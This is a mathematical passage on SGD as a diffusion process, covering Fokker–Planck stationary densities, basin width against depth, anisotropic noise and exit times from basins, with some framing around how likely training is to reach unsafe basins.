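A diffusion describes the random path of a single run. If a very large number of runs start from the same parameters but draw different minibatches, their density $p(\theta,t)$ gives the probability of finding any one run near $\theta$ at time $t$. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how this density changes over time, and the stationary distribution is a density that the equation leaves unchanged.

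### Conservation of probability

Start with one parameter. Over a short time $h$, the diffusion model of SGD moves a run by an amount $\Delta$ with mean $-f'(\theta)h$ and mean square $\eta\Sigma(\theta)h$, up to much smaller terms. Take any smooth function $g$ that is zero far from the origin. A Taylor expansion of $g(\theta+\Delta)$ to second order, averaged over all the runs, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int g\,p\,d\theta = \int \Big(-f'g' + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\Sigma\, g''\Big)\,p\,d\theta .$$

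Integration by parts moves the derivatives from $g$ onto the other factors. The result holds for every $g$, so the density must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}, \qquad J = -f'p - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\frac{\partial(\Sigma p)}{\partial\theta} .$$

$J$ is the probability current, the net rate at which runs cross the point $\theta$ from left to right. The probability between two points $a$ and $b$ changes at the rate $J(a)-J(b)$, so under the equation runs neither appear nor disappear. The first part of $J$ comes from runs moving downhill. The second comes from noise. If there are more runs just to the left of a point than just to the right, more of them cross it rightwards by chance than leftwards.

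With $d$ parameters the current has a component in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot J, \qquad J_i = -p\,\partial_i f - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_j \partial_j(\Sigma_{ij}\,p) .$$

The Fokker–Planck equation is exact for a diffusion with Gaussian noise. For other noise, the Kramers–Moyal expansion behind it has further terms. By Pawula's theorem, which Helias and colleagues cite, this expansion either ends after the first or second term or never ends. So adding a single term for the skew can't make the equation exact for skewed gradient noise.

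### Zero current and the Gibbs density

In one dimension, the probability current of a stationary density is the same everywhere. If the loss keeps runs from escaping to infinity, the current is zero far from the origin, so it is zero everywhere.

With several parameters, zero current is enough for stationarity, and with equal, constant noise a density with zero current exists. Put $\Sigma = s^2 I$ and $J = 0$:

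$$-p\,\nabla f - \frac{\eta s^2}{2}\,\nabla p = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla\log p = -\frac{2}{\eta s^2}\,\nabla f .$$

Integrating gives the Gibbs density

$$p(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2f(\theta)}{\eta s^2}\Big), \qquad Z = \int \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2f(\theta)}{\eta s^2}\Big)\,d\theta .$$

The stationary density has the form $\exp(-f/T)$ with effective temperature $T = \eta s^2/2$. Physicists call the zero-current condition detailed balance, which means that equal numbers of runs cross in each direction between any two neighbouring points.

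Nobody can compute $Z$ for a large network, since it is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, but it cancels when we compare the densities at two points. At $T = 0.005$, a point with loss 0.05 lower than another has $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the density of the other, whatever the rest of the loss surface looks like. We lose this convenient property of the Gibbs density when the noise is unequal.

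### The quadratic loss

For a bowl $f = \lambda\theta^2/2$ with curvature $\lambda$, the Gibbs density is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\eta s^2/(2\lambda)$. Here we can also solve the equation at every earlier time. Multiplying it by $\theta$ or $\theta^2$ and integrating gives equations for the mean $m$ and the variance $v$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\lambda m, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -2\lambda v + \eta s^2 .$$

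A run that starts at $\theta_0$ therefore has a Gaussian distribution with

$$m(t) = \theta_0\,e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad v(t) = \frac{\eta s^2}{2\lambda}\big(1 - e^{-2\lambda t}\big) .$$

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the mean loses 99% of its starting value in $4.6/\lambda$ units of time, or $4.6/(\eta\lambda)$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, that is 46 steps for $\lambda = 1$ and 46,000 steps for $\lambda = 0.001$. A run can therefore have settled in its steep directions while it has hardly begun to settle in its shallow ones.

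SGD's discrete steps make the true variance $2/(2-\eta\lambda)$ times as large:

$$v = \frac{\eta s^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)} .$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = s = 1$, the stationary variance $v$ is 0.0526 for SGD and 0.050 for the diffusion. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived exact relations that explain the gap. For the bowl, one of them is $2\lambda v = \eta(s^2 + \lambda^2 v)$. The term in parentheses is the mean square of the minibatch gradient, and the diffusion keeps only the noise part, $s^2$.

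A 5% error in the variance has little effect on typical behaviour but matters more for rare events. Suppose the gradient noise is Gaussian and the failure region starts at $\theta = 1$. The diffusion approximation gives a long-run probability of 3.9 in a million of being in that region, but the true probability is 6.5 in a million. If the region starts at $\theta = 2$, the approximation is too low by a factor of more than seven.

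Under the Gaussian, a run with many parameters is almost never very close to the minimum, even though the density is highest there, because there is far more volume a little further out. Each direction contributes $\eta s^2/4$ to the average loss regardless of its curvature, so the average loss is $d\,\eta s^2/4$ above the minimum. With 10,000 parameters and $\eta s^2 = 0.0001$, that is 0.25, with a standard deviation of only 0.0035. Oberman's assumption that the minimum of the loss is safe is therefore not very reassuring by itself. It matters more whether models with a loss about 0.25 above the minimum are safe.

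Image generators called diffusion models use the same mathematics. Their forward process adds noise to a picture $x$ by the rule $dx = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dW$, and a network learns to reverse it. Each pixel follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process whose stationary distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Changing $\beta$ changes the speed of the noising but not that Gaussian, because the drift and the noise variance both scale with $\beta$. In SGD, the drift scales with the step size and the noise variance with its square, so changing the step size changes the stationary distribution. Designers of diffusion models also choose how long the noising runs. Once the integral of $\beta$ over time reaches 10, less than 1% of the original picture's amplitude remains, so sampling can start from pure noise.

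### Width against depth

The Gibbs density at a point depends only on the loss there, but the probability of a basin also depends on how much room it contains. If the loss near a minimum $\theta^\ast$ is roughly quadratic with curvatures $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, the basin's share is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2f(\theta^\ast)}{\eta s^2}\Big)\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\frac{\pi\eta s^2}{\lambda_i}} .$$

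Suppose a narrow basin has loss 0 and curvature 100 in ten directions, while a wide basin has loss 0.05 and curvature 1 in those directions, and the two are alike in all other directions. The wide basin is ten times as broad in each of the ten directions, so it has $10^{10}$ times the volume. Its higher loss multiplies its probability relative to the narrow basin by $\exp(-0.1/\eta s^2)$.

| $\eta s^2$ | Factor for the higher loss | Mass of the wide basin relative to the narrow one |
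|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | 450,000 |
| 0.005 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | 21 |
| 0.004 | $1.4\times10^{-11}$ | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ |

The two are equal at $\eta s^2 = 0.1/\ln(10^{10})$, or about 0.0043. Reducing the step size by a fifth, from the second row to the third, is enough to reverse which basin dominates. If the narrow basin is the unsafe one, this reduction moves most of the long-run probability into the failure region. (Whether a real run lasts long enough to move between the basins is a separate matter.)

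We can restate the competition as a single quantity. Among all densities, the Gibbs density minimises the free energy

$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[f] - T\,H(p) ,$$

where the entropy $H(p) = -\int p\log p\,d\theta$ measures how spread out $p$ is. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*, prove that a free energy of this kind only ever falls as the density evolves under the Fokker–Planck equation. At a high temperature the entropy term dominates and favours wide basins. At a low temperature the loss dominates.

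In a large network, the width factor can be extremely sensitive to small differences in curvature. If one basin has 1% lower curvature than another in each of a million directions, its width factor is larger by $0.99^{-500{,}000}$, or about $10^{2182}$. To offset that, its minimum would have to be higher by about 5,000 times the temperature. Computing the two basins' shares therefore requires the product of all the curvatures, and small systematic errors in estimating them can change the result.

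### Noise that depends on position

The derivation didn't require $\Sigma$ to be constant. With one parameter, setting the current to zero gives

$$p(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\Sigma(\theta)}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2}{\eta}\int^{\theta}\frac{f'(z)}{\Sigma(z)}\,dz\Big) .$$

On a flat stretch of loss, $p$ is proportional to $1/\Sigma$, so a run spends four times as long in places where the noise variance is a quarter as large. Expanding the derivative in the current gives

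$$J = -\Big(f' + \frac{\eta}{2}\Sigma'\Big)p - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\Sigma\,p' .$$

The extra drift term $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\Sigma'$ shifts the density towards regions with less noise, as an additional slope would. The average step of an individual run is still $-\eta f'$, but runs accumulate in these regions because they leave them more slowly.

Suppose two wells have the same minimum loss and the same curvature, a barrier of height 0.1 separates them, and $\eta = 0.01$. With equal noise, each well holds half of the probability. If the noise variance is instead 1 in the left well and 4 in the right, switching at the top of the barrier, the formula above gives the left well about 6.5 million times as much probability as the right, although the loss is unchanged. The shares now also depend on the barrier's height, whereas under equal noise they depend only on the wells.

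Position-dependent noise can also produce the power laws that multiplicative noise causes in discrete SGD. Let the noise variance around a minimum grow as $s^2 + c\,\theta^2$. The stationary density is then

$$p(\theta) \propto \big(s^2 + c\,\theta^2\big)^{-1-\lambda/(\eta c)} .$$

With $\lambda = c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this density looks much like a Gaussian near the minimum, but the probability of being farther than $x$ from the minimum falls like $x^{-21}$ for large $x$. If $s = 0$, the noise vanishes at the minimum and the formula's integral diverges around $\theta = 0$, so it is not a probability density. The runs then converge to the minimum, and the stationary distribution is a point mass there.

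### Noise that depends on direction

When there are several parameters, a stationary density can have a nonzero probability current. Stationarity only requires that as much probability flows into every small region as flows out, and a current that flows in loops satisfies this.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, solve the case of a quadratic loss with constant noise. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance barely changes in the region the run visits, that the steps are small enough for a diffusion, and that the loss there is nearly quadratic. Write $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the bowl's curvature. The stationary density is a Gaussian whose covariance $V$ satisfies

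$$HV + VH = \eta\,\Sigma .$$

In coordinates along the axes of the bowl, the solution is $V_{ij} = \eta\,\Sigma_{ij}/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. When the noise is equal in every direction, this reduces to the variance $\eta s^2/(2\lambda_i)$. When the noise is proportional to the curvature, $\Sigma = cH$, then $V = \tfrac{\eta c}{2}I$ and the run spreads equally far in steep and shallow directions, so two models with the same loss can have very different densities. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei predicted a covariance close to the one they measured in a linear regression on wine-quality data.

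For an example with a current, take two parameters with curvatures 1 and 3, and noise of variance 1 in each with correlation 0.8. At the stationary density, the current divided by $p$ is

$$\Big(-H + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\Sigma V^{-1}\Big)\theta ,$$

which works out as a steady circulation around the minimum. The average flow completes a loop in about 6.5 units of time, or 650 steps at $\eta = 0.01$. The cloud of runs keeps its shape while the runs inside it circulate.

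For general losses, Chaudhari and Soatto define a potential $\Phi = -T\log p$, where $p$ is the stationary density and $T$ depends only on the step size and the batch size, so that $p = \exp(-\Phi/T)$. They assume that $p$ is unique and that the leftover part of the drift neither creates nor absorbs probability. Under these assumptions, they conclude that $\Phi$ equals the loss only if the noise is the same in all directions. In general, the most likely parameters are therefore not the minima of the loss. In one of their two-parameter examples, the run circles a saddle point.

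Two of their statements go too far. They hold that any unequal noise produces a circulating force, but if the axes of the noise line up with those of a quadratic bowl, each coordinate is a separate one-parameter problem and has no current. They also hold that $\Phi$ does not depend on the step size. The one-parameter formula gives

$$\Phi(\theta) = \int^{\theta}\frac{f'(z)}{\Sigma(z)}\,dz + \frac{\eta}{2}\log\Sigma(\theta)$$

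when $T = \eta/2$, and its second term grows with $\eta$ wherever the noise varies with position. A potential fitted at one step size is therefore only an approximation at another.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured gradient noise in small image classifiers and found that its covariance matrix had a rank between 0.3% and 2% of its dimension, so the noise acted in only a small fraction of directions. The spread of noise strengths was almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training.

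The stationary distribution can spread in directions that have no gradient noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei say that if the noise lacks some directions, so does the stationary spread, but this holds only if the drift never turns a movement in the noisy directions into one in the others. With curvatures 1 and 3 and noise only along the direction (1, 1), $V$ is $\eta$ times a matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.17 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, which has full rank. Each push along (1, 1) decays faster in one coordinate than in the other, which moves the run off that line. A failure region can therefore be within reach even if the gradient noise never points towards it.

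The evidence for loops in real training is weaker than the evidence for unequal noise. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small fully connected network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs and discarded the first 1,000. The changes in the weights contained slow components, and the weights stayed correlated over very long lags. They interpreted this as a sign of loops, but slow relaxation in nearly flat directions also produces long correlations, and a run that is still drifting produces slow components. A more direct test would measure the area a run sweeps out around its average position in a chosen plane, counting clockwise and anticlockwise movement with opposite signs. This signed area averages to zero when there are no currents.

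In principle, a developer could restore the Gibbs form by replacing the single step size with a matrix. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei show that for a quadratic loss, multiplying each gradient by a matrix proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the stationary covariance proportional to $H^{-1}$, as it is under equal noise. The number of entries in this matrix is the square of the number of parameters, which makes the method impractical for a large network.

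### When no stationary distribution exists

The Gibbs formula is a probability density only if $Z$ is finite. In the simplest case where it is infinite, the loss has a flat direction that extends forever. With equal noise, the run walks randomly along this direction, and the variance $\eta s^2 t$ grows without limit. Such directions are common. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that in a network made only of matrix multiplications, the loss stays the same if you multiply a layer by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer.

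Weight decay confines the parameters along these directions. It adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}|\theta|^2$ to the loss, which gives a flat direction curvature $\gamma$ and stationary variance $\eta s^2/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the variance is 5, a hundred times that of a direction with curvature 1. The distribution takes thousands of steps to spread that far.

A loss can also fall forever. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low confidence in the right answer. If a network classifies every training example correctly, increasing the weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss further. Yaida gives this as a case without a stationary state, because the squared length of the weight vector grows without bound, like the logarithm of time.

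An intermediate case is a loss $f$ that grows like $a\log|\theta|$ far from the origin. The Gibbs density then falls like $|\theta|^{-2a/(\eta s^2)}$, and its integral is finite only if $2a/(\eta s^2) > d$. A stationary distribution therefore exists only for step sizes $\eta < 2a/(ds^2)$, a bound that shrinks as the number of parameters $d$ grows.

The run may also settle in a place that depends on where it started. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, the noise and the drift are both zero along the unused directions, so the parameters keep their starting values there. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) finds that the behaviour of SGD changes when an unregularised linear model becomes complex enough to fit its data exactly. The run behaves like a system in equilibrium on only one side of this threshold.

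### Tests on networks

Yaida's relations make it possible to check a real run against the assumption of stationarity. The first comes from the squared length of the weights. One step changes it by $-2\eta\,\theta\cdot g + \eta^2|g|^2$, where $g$ is the minibatch gradient, and in a stationary state the average change is zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\theta\cdot\nabla f] = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|g|^2 .$$

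This equation doesn't require diffusion, Gaussian noise or any assumption about the shape of the loss. Yaida tested it on a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested a version for momentum on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Both tests used minibatches of 100 and weight decay of 0.01. After 100 epochs at step size 0.1, the averages of the equation's two sides had come together. They also came together at each of several smaller step sizes, but smaller steps took longer.

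Agreement between the two sides is weaker evidence than it may seem. For plain SGD, adding up the changes over $n$ steps shows that the two measured averages always differ by exactly

$$\frac{|\theta_{\text{start}}|^2 - |\theta_{\text{end}}|^2}{2\eta n} .$$

The test therefore detects whether the length of the weight vector has stopped changing. A run that has spent all its time in one basin out of thousands would pass, as implied by Yaida's warning that the relations are necessary but not sufficient for stationarity.

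Yaida's second relation gives more information about the loss surface. For small step sizes, the average squared length of the true gradient should be proportional to $\eta$ if the curvature and the noise are roughly constant over the region the run visits. The plot was straight up to a step size of about 0.01 on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 it was already clearly curved at about 0.001. The quadratic solution with constant noise therefore describes the CIFAR-10 network poorly at the step sizes people normally use.

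Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, tested how the long-run spread depends on the training settings. They studied networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number, a property that normalisation layers give to much of a modern network. The loss then depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Directions form a sphere, which is finite, so the direction cannot escape to infinity.

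The length $r$ of the vector needs its own balance. The gradient is always at right angles to the weights, so each step lengthens them slightly, while weight decay shortens them. If $s^2$ is the noise variance per coordinate at length 1, the variance at length $r$ is $s^2/r^2$, and the two effects cancel at

$$r^4 = \frac{\eta s^2(d-1)}{2\gamma} .$$

Under equal noise, the directions follow a Gibbs density with temperature

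$$T = \frac{\eta s^2}{2r^2} = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\gamma s^2}{2(d-1)}} .$$

Stronger weight decay raises the temperature because it shortens the weights, and shorter weights turn through a larger angle at each step. In a simulation with three parameters and artificial equal noise, the average loss and the entropy matched the exact Gibbs values.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues then trained a thin version of the image classifier ResNet-18, with 43,692 parameters, on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of step size and weight decay. The length of the weights followed the formula except when both settings were large. They estimated the entropy $S$ from the distances between 1,000 saved weight vectors, taken 25 steps apart. The theory predicts

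$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\gamma} = \frac{d-1}{2} ,$$

and after smoothing the estimates, they found that the two sides differed by at most about 3%.

This is good evidence for the scaling but little evidence about the density itself. The entropy is the entropy of the directions plus $(d-1)\log r$, and the formula for $r$ already accounts for the whole of $(d-1)/2$. The remaining claim to test is that the spread of the directions depends on $\eta$ and $\gamma$ only through their product, which could be true of many densities besides the Gibbs one. The noise in the real network was unequal, so the relevant potential was $\Phi$, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not write down. They also had to assume that the error in the entropy estimate was about the same at every setting. This error shrinks as $N^{-2/d}$, where $N$ is the number of saved vectors,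 and the factor is 0.9997 for 1,000 vectors in 43,692 dimensions. The saved vectors span only 25,000 steps, so they cannot reveal regions that the run visits less than once in that many steps.

In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) compared predicted and measured distributions of the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Assuming equal noise, they derived a stationary density for these values and fitted it to the large ones in trained networks. The fit had roughly the right shape but significantly underpredicted the number of large values, which they attribute to unequal noise. A model with this error would also underestimate how often training reaches a failure region in the tail.

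Corlouer and colleagues obtained an explicit density from realistic noise by choosing a simpler network. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. They trained such networks to reproduce a fixed target matrix, the teacher, and followed one mode, meaning how much of one of the teacher's singular values the network has learned. If the layers stay balanced and the modes do not mix, each mode obeys its own one-parameter diffusion. For a network with $L$ layers, batch size $b$, learned amount $w$ and target value $a$, the noise variance per unit time is

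$$D(w) = \frac{\eta}{b}\,L^2\big(2(a-w)^2 + \sigma^2\big)\,w^{4(L-1)/L} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, random errors in the training answers.

Without label noise, $D$ is zero at $w = a$. The stationary distribution is then a point mass, as in the one-parameter case with vanishing noise. With label noise, it is approximately Gaussian with variance

$$\frac{\eta L}{2b}\,\sigma^2\,a^{2(L-1)/L} .$$

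For a target value of 1, the variance is proportional to the number of layers, so a deeper network fluctuates more at the same step size.

In the experiments without label noise, the largest mode under SGD ended up concentrated at the teacher's value of 1. Simulated diffusions spread out somewhat more with position-dependent noise, and most with equal noise. Corlouer and colleagues attributed the extra spread under position-dependent noise to the simulation's time steps, and it did shrink when they made the steps finer. With label noise of variance 0.1, SGD's final distribution was roughly Gaussian, as the formula predicts. They suspect that this distribution would also eventually collapse to a point, but the formula for a single mode gives no reason to expect this, because label noise keeps the mode moving even at its target.

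Corlouer and colleagues cite a result by Wang and Jacot that, in deep linear networks, SGD does not jump from a lower-rank solution to a higher-rank one, whereas Langevin dynamics, whose noise is equal in all directions, has a positive probability of doing so.

Language-model training resembles the case with label noise. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so even the best possible model makes errors on individual examples, and its gradient noise does not vanish at the minimum.

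## How long training stays in one basin

If a run is too short to move between basins many times, the useful quantities are the fraction of time it spends in each part of its current basin and the probability that it leaves before training ends.

### The quasi-stationary distribution

Let $\Omega$ be a region of parameter space, such as a basin, and let the exit time $\tau$ be the first time at which the run is outside it. A distribution $\nu$ on $\Omega$ is quasi-stationary if, for every time $t$ and every set $A$ inside $\Omega$,

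$$\mathbb{P}_\nu(\theta_t \in A \mid \tau > t) = \nu(A) .$$

The subscript means that the run starts from parameters drawn from $\nu$. If we start a million runs this way and discard those that leave the basin before time $t$, the parameters of the remaining runs at time $t$ still have distribution $\nu$.

Lelièvre (2012), in *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes*, explains why this distribution is so useful. Under Langevin dynamics in a bounded region, the runs that have not yet left converge to $\nu$, wherever in the region they started. From $\nu$, the exit time is exponential, so for some rate $\lambda_1$

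$$\mathbb{P}_\nu(\tau > t) = e^{-\lambda_1 t} .$$

The time of the exit is also independent of the place.

The exponential law holds because runs that survive to time $t$ have distribution $\nu$ again, so their chance of surviving a further time $u$ is the same as it was at the start. This gives $\mathbb{P}_\nu(\tau > t+u) = \mathbb{P}_\nu(\tau > t)\,\mathbb{P}_\nu(\tau > u)$, which only an exponential satisfies. Late exits also happen at the same places, in the same proportions, as early ones, because the survivors still have distribution $\nu$. A longer run is therefore more likely to leave the basin, but if it does leave, the direction is no more likely to be a bad one.

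These arguments use only the definition and the Markov property, so they also hold for SGD with discrete steps and unequal noise, provided that a quasi-stationary distribution exists. $\Omega$ can also be a region other than a basin. If it is everything outside the failure region, then $\tau$ is the time of first entry into the failure region, and $\lambda_1$ is the rate at which settled runs enter it.

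### Settling before leaving

With equal noise, the distribution has an explicit form. Write $h = \eta s^2$ and treat the edge of $\Omega$ as absorbing, so that a run disappears when it touches the edge. The density of the surviving runs is then a sum of decaying terms,

$$p(\theta,t) = e^{-2f(\theta)/h}\sum_{k\ge1} c_k\, e^{-\lambda_k t}\, u_k(\theta), \qquad 0 < \lambda_1 < \lambda_2 \le \dots$$

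Each $u_k$ is an eigenfunction: it is zero on the edge, and inside $\Omega$ it satisfies

$$\frac{h}{2}\Delta u_k - \nabla f\cdot\nabla u_k = -\lambda_k u_k .$$

The first term decays most slowly, so $\nu$ is proportional to $u_1 e^{-2f/h}$, the Gibbs density multiplied by that term's eigenfunction. In a deep basin, $u_1$ is almost constant in the interior and falls to zero at the edge, because a run near the edge is likely to leave soon. At $h = 0.1$, next to a ridge with curvature −1, $u_1$ is 84% of its interior value at a distance of 0.32 from the ridge.

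Relative to the first term, the second shrinks like $e^{-(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)t}$. Settling therefore takes about $1/(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)$, while the mean exit time is $1/\lambda_1$. The quasi-stationary distribution describes a run well only if

$$\lambda_1 \ll \lambda_2 - \lambda_1 .$$

If settling is 1,000 times faster than leaving, a run that starts from $\nu$ has a 0.1% chance of leaving within one settling time. If the two rates are equal, the chance is 63%, and most runs leave before the distribution is of much use in describing them.

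In a deep bowl, $\lambda_2$ is about the smallest curvature, so a single nearly flat direction can make the test fail. Such a direction doesn't matter if the loss splits into separate parts and neither the barrier nor the failure region involves it, because the exit then doesn't depend on whether that direction has settled.

### The Eyring–Kramers exit time

Take one parameter, with a minimum at $a$ of curvature $\lambda$ and a ridge at $b$ of curvature $-\mu$. Let $\Delta = f(b)-f(a)$ be the height of the barrier. Probability leaks out so slowly that the current $J$ is nearly the same everywhere between $a$ and $b$. We can write it as

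$$J = -\frac{h}{2}\,e^{-2f/h}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\Big(e^{2f/h}\,p\Big) .$$

Multiply by $e^{2f/h}$ and integrate from $a$ to a point $c$ beyond the ridge, where $p$ is negligible:

$$J\int_a^c e^{2f/h}\,d\theta = \frac{h}{2}\,e^{2f(a)/h}\,p(a) .$$

Almost all of the integral comes from near the ridge, where it is about $e^{2f(b)/h}\sqrt{\pi h/\mu}$. The basin holds probability $p(a)\sqrt{\pi h/\lambda}$. Dividing the current by this probability gives the exit rate, and its inverse is the mean exit time:

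$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{\lambda\mu}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\Delta}{\eta s^2}\Big) .$$

This is the Eyring–Kramers formula. Dividing its exit time by $\eta$ gives the exit time in steps. With a barrier of 0.5, both curvatures equal to 1 and $s = 1$, the formula gives the following values.

| Step size $\eta$ | Mean exit time in steps | Chance of leaving within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
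| 0.2 | 4,700 | nearly 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 million | 7% |
| 0.07 | 140 million | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 61 billion | 1.6 in a million |

Halving the step size from 0.1 to 0.05 makes training stay in the basin 44,000 times longer. When the step size falls over time, nearly all the risk of leaving a given basin comes early in the run.

The exponential also magnifies errors in the estimated barrier height. If the true height is 0.45, exits come 2.7 times sooner at $\eta = 0.1$ and 7.4 times sooner at $\eta = 0.05$.

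The table covers only full crossings. In *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law*, Lelièvre, Le Peutrec and Nectoux (2018) point out that a run that reaches the ridge falls back about half the time, so the diffusion first touches the ridge at twice the crossing rate. At $\eta = 0.1$, the first touch takes about 690,000 steps on average and has a 13% chance of happening within 100,000 steps. This is the relevant probability if the failure region starts exactly at the ridge.

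A failure region may also start partway up the slope. For an edge at $z$ where the loss is still rising, Lelièvre and colleagues give a formula that in one dimension becomes

$$\lambda_1 \approx f'(z)\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\pi h}}\;e^{-2(f(z)-f(a))/h} .$$

In a bowl of curvature 1 with the edge at $\theta = 1$, the loss at the edge is again 0.5 above the minimum. At $\eta = 0.1$ the diffusion now gets there in about 120,000 steps, several times sooner than it touches the ridge. Near a ridge the ground is almost level and a run lingers, so a given amount of time there amounts to few separate visits. On a slope the run soon falls back, and the same amount of time amounts to many. (SGD touches an edge somewhat less often than the diffusion, because its steps can miss brief crossings.)

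With many parameters the exit goes over a pass, a saddle point with one downhill direction, and the rate becomes

$$k = \frac{\mu}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\det H(a)}{|\det H(b)|}}\;e^{-2\Delta/h} ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The determinants compare the width of the pass with the width of the basin. If the pass has 1% lower curvature than the basin in each of 1,000 other directions, exits are about 150 times more frequent. The barrier height alone is therefore a poor guide in a large network.

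If there are several ways out, the total exit rate is the sum of their rates. Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues (2019) prove in *The exit from a metastable state* that as the noise shrinks, exits from the quasi-stationary distribution concentrate at points where the region's edge is lowest, even if the region contains several minima. At a finite step size, some exits still go over higher passes. Suppose one pass leads to a safe basin and another, 0.1 higher but otherwise identical, leads to an unsafe one. About 12% of exits lead to the unsafe basin at $\eta = 0.1$, and about 1.8% at $\eta = 0.05$.

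### Exit rates under SGD's own noise

All of this assumes equal noise. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, instead take the noise covariance to be $H/B$, with $B$ the minibatch size. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the two sides had a correlation of up to 0.999. The temperature along the way out is then $\eta\lambda/2B$ near the minimum and $\eta\mu/2B$ near the pass, and their mean exit time is

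$$\frac{2\pi}{\mu}\exp\!\Big[\frac{2B\Delta}{\eta}\Big(\frac{q}{\lambda}+\frac{1-q}{\mu}\Big)\Big] ,$$

where $q$, between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the climb made at the first temperature. Curvature is now inside the exponential. With $2B\Delta/\eta = 100$ and both curvatures equal to 10, the exponential is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With both curvatures equal to 5 it is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Under Langevin dynamics, the same change in one dimension would only double the exit time. If the formula is right, SGD leaves sharp minima far more readily than flat ones. A sharp basin would be a poor trap, whether the models in it are safe or not.

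Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function and on fully connected networks ten units wide, repeating each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape rate varied as predicted with batch size, step size and sharpness. The evidence on sharpness is weaker, though, because they varied sharpness by replacing $f(\theta)$ with $f(\sqrt{k}\,\theta)$. Plain SGD on the rescaled loss with step size $\eta$ is the same process as SGD on the original loss with step size $k\eta$, so the sharpness test repeats the step-size test in other units rather than comparing a sharp minimum with a flat one in the same network.

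Their noise depends on curvature but not on the loss. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) argue that for squared-error loss the noise covariance near a minimum is about $2f(\theta)H/B$, so it also scales with the loss $f(\theta)$. In two image classifiers, they found the noise roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) also models noise that varies with position, because both the curvature and the slope differ between minibatches.

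Putting noise proportional to the loss into the one-parameter stationary density turns the exponential into a power, since the integral of $f'/f$ is $\log f$. The exit rate of Mori and colleagues is

$$k \approx \frac{\sqrt{\lambda\mu}}{2\pi}\Big[\frac{f(b)}{f(a)}\Big]^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta\lambda}+1-\frac n2\right)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. What matters now is the ratio of the losses instead of their difference. Take $B/\eta\lambda = 10$ and $n = 2$. A climb from 0.5 to 1.0 costs a factor of $2^{10}$, about 1,000. A climb from 0.1 to 0.6 is just as high but costs $6^{10}$, about 60 million. At zero loss there is no noise and no exit at all, whereas a constant-noise formula would still predict one.

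The researchers trained a network with ten hidden units on 10,000 digit images until the loss was about 0.035. They then changed the settings and timed how long the loss took to pass various thresholds. The times followed a power law with the predicted exponent when they set $n = 9$, close to their estimate of about 10. They used loss thresholds because it is hard to tell when a run crosses a barrier, so the experiment confirms how slowly the loss climbs but does not test the crossing itself.

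The power law matters most when the loss at the minimum is close to zero. If the barrier is small compared with that loss, then $(1+\Delta/f(a))^{-m}$ is nearly $e^{-m\Delta/f(a)}$, which is the exponential form. Language models are probably in the second case, since their loss never gets near zero.

The quasi-potential covers any Gaussian noise whose covariance $\Sigma$ is invertible. It assigns a cost to each path $\varphi$,

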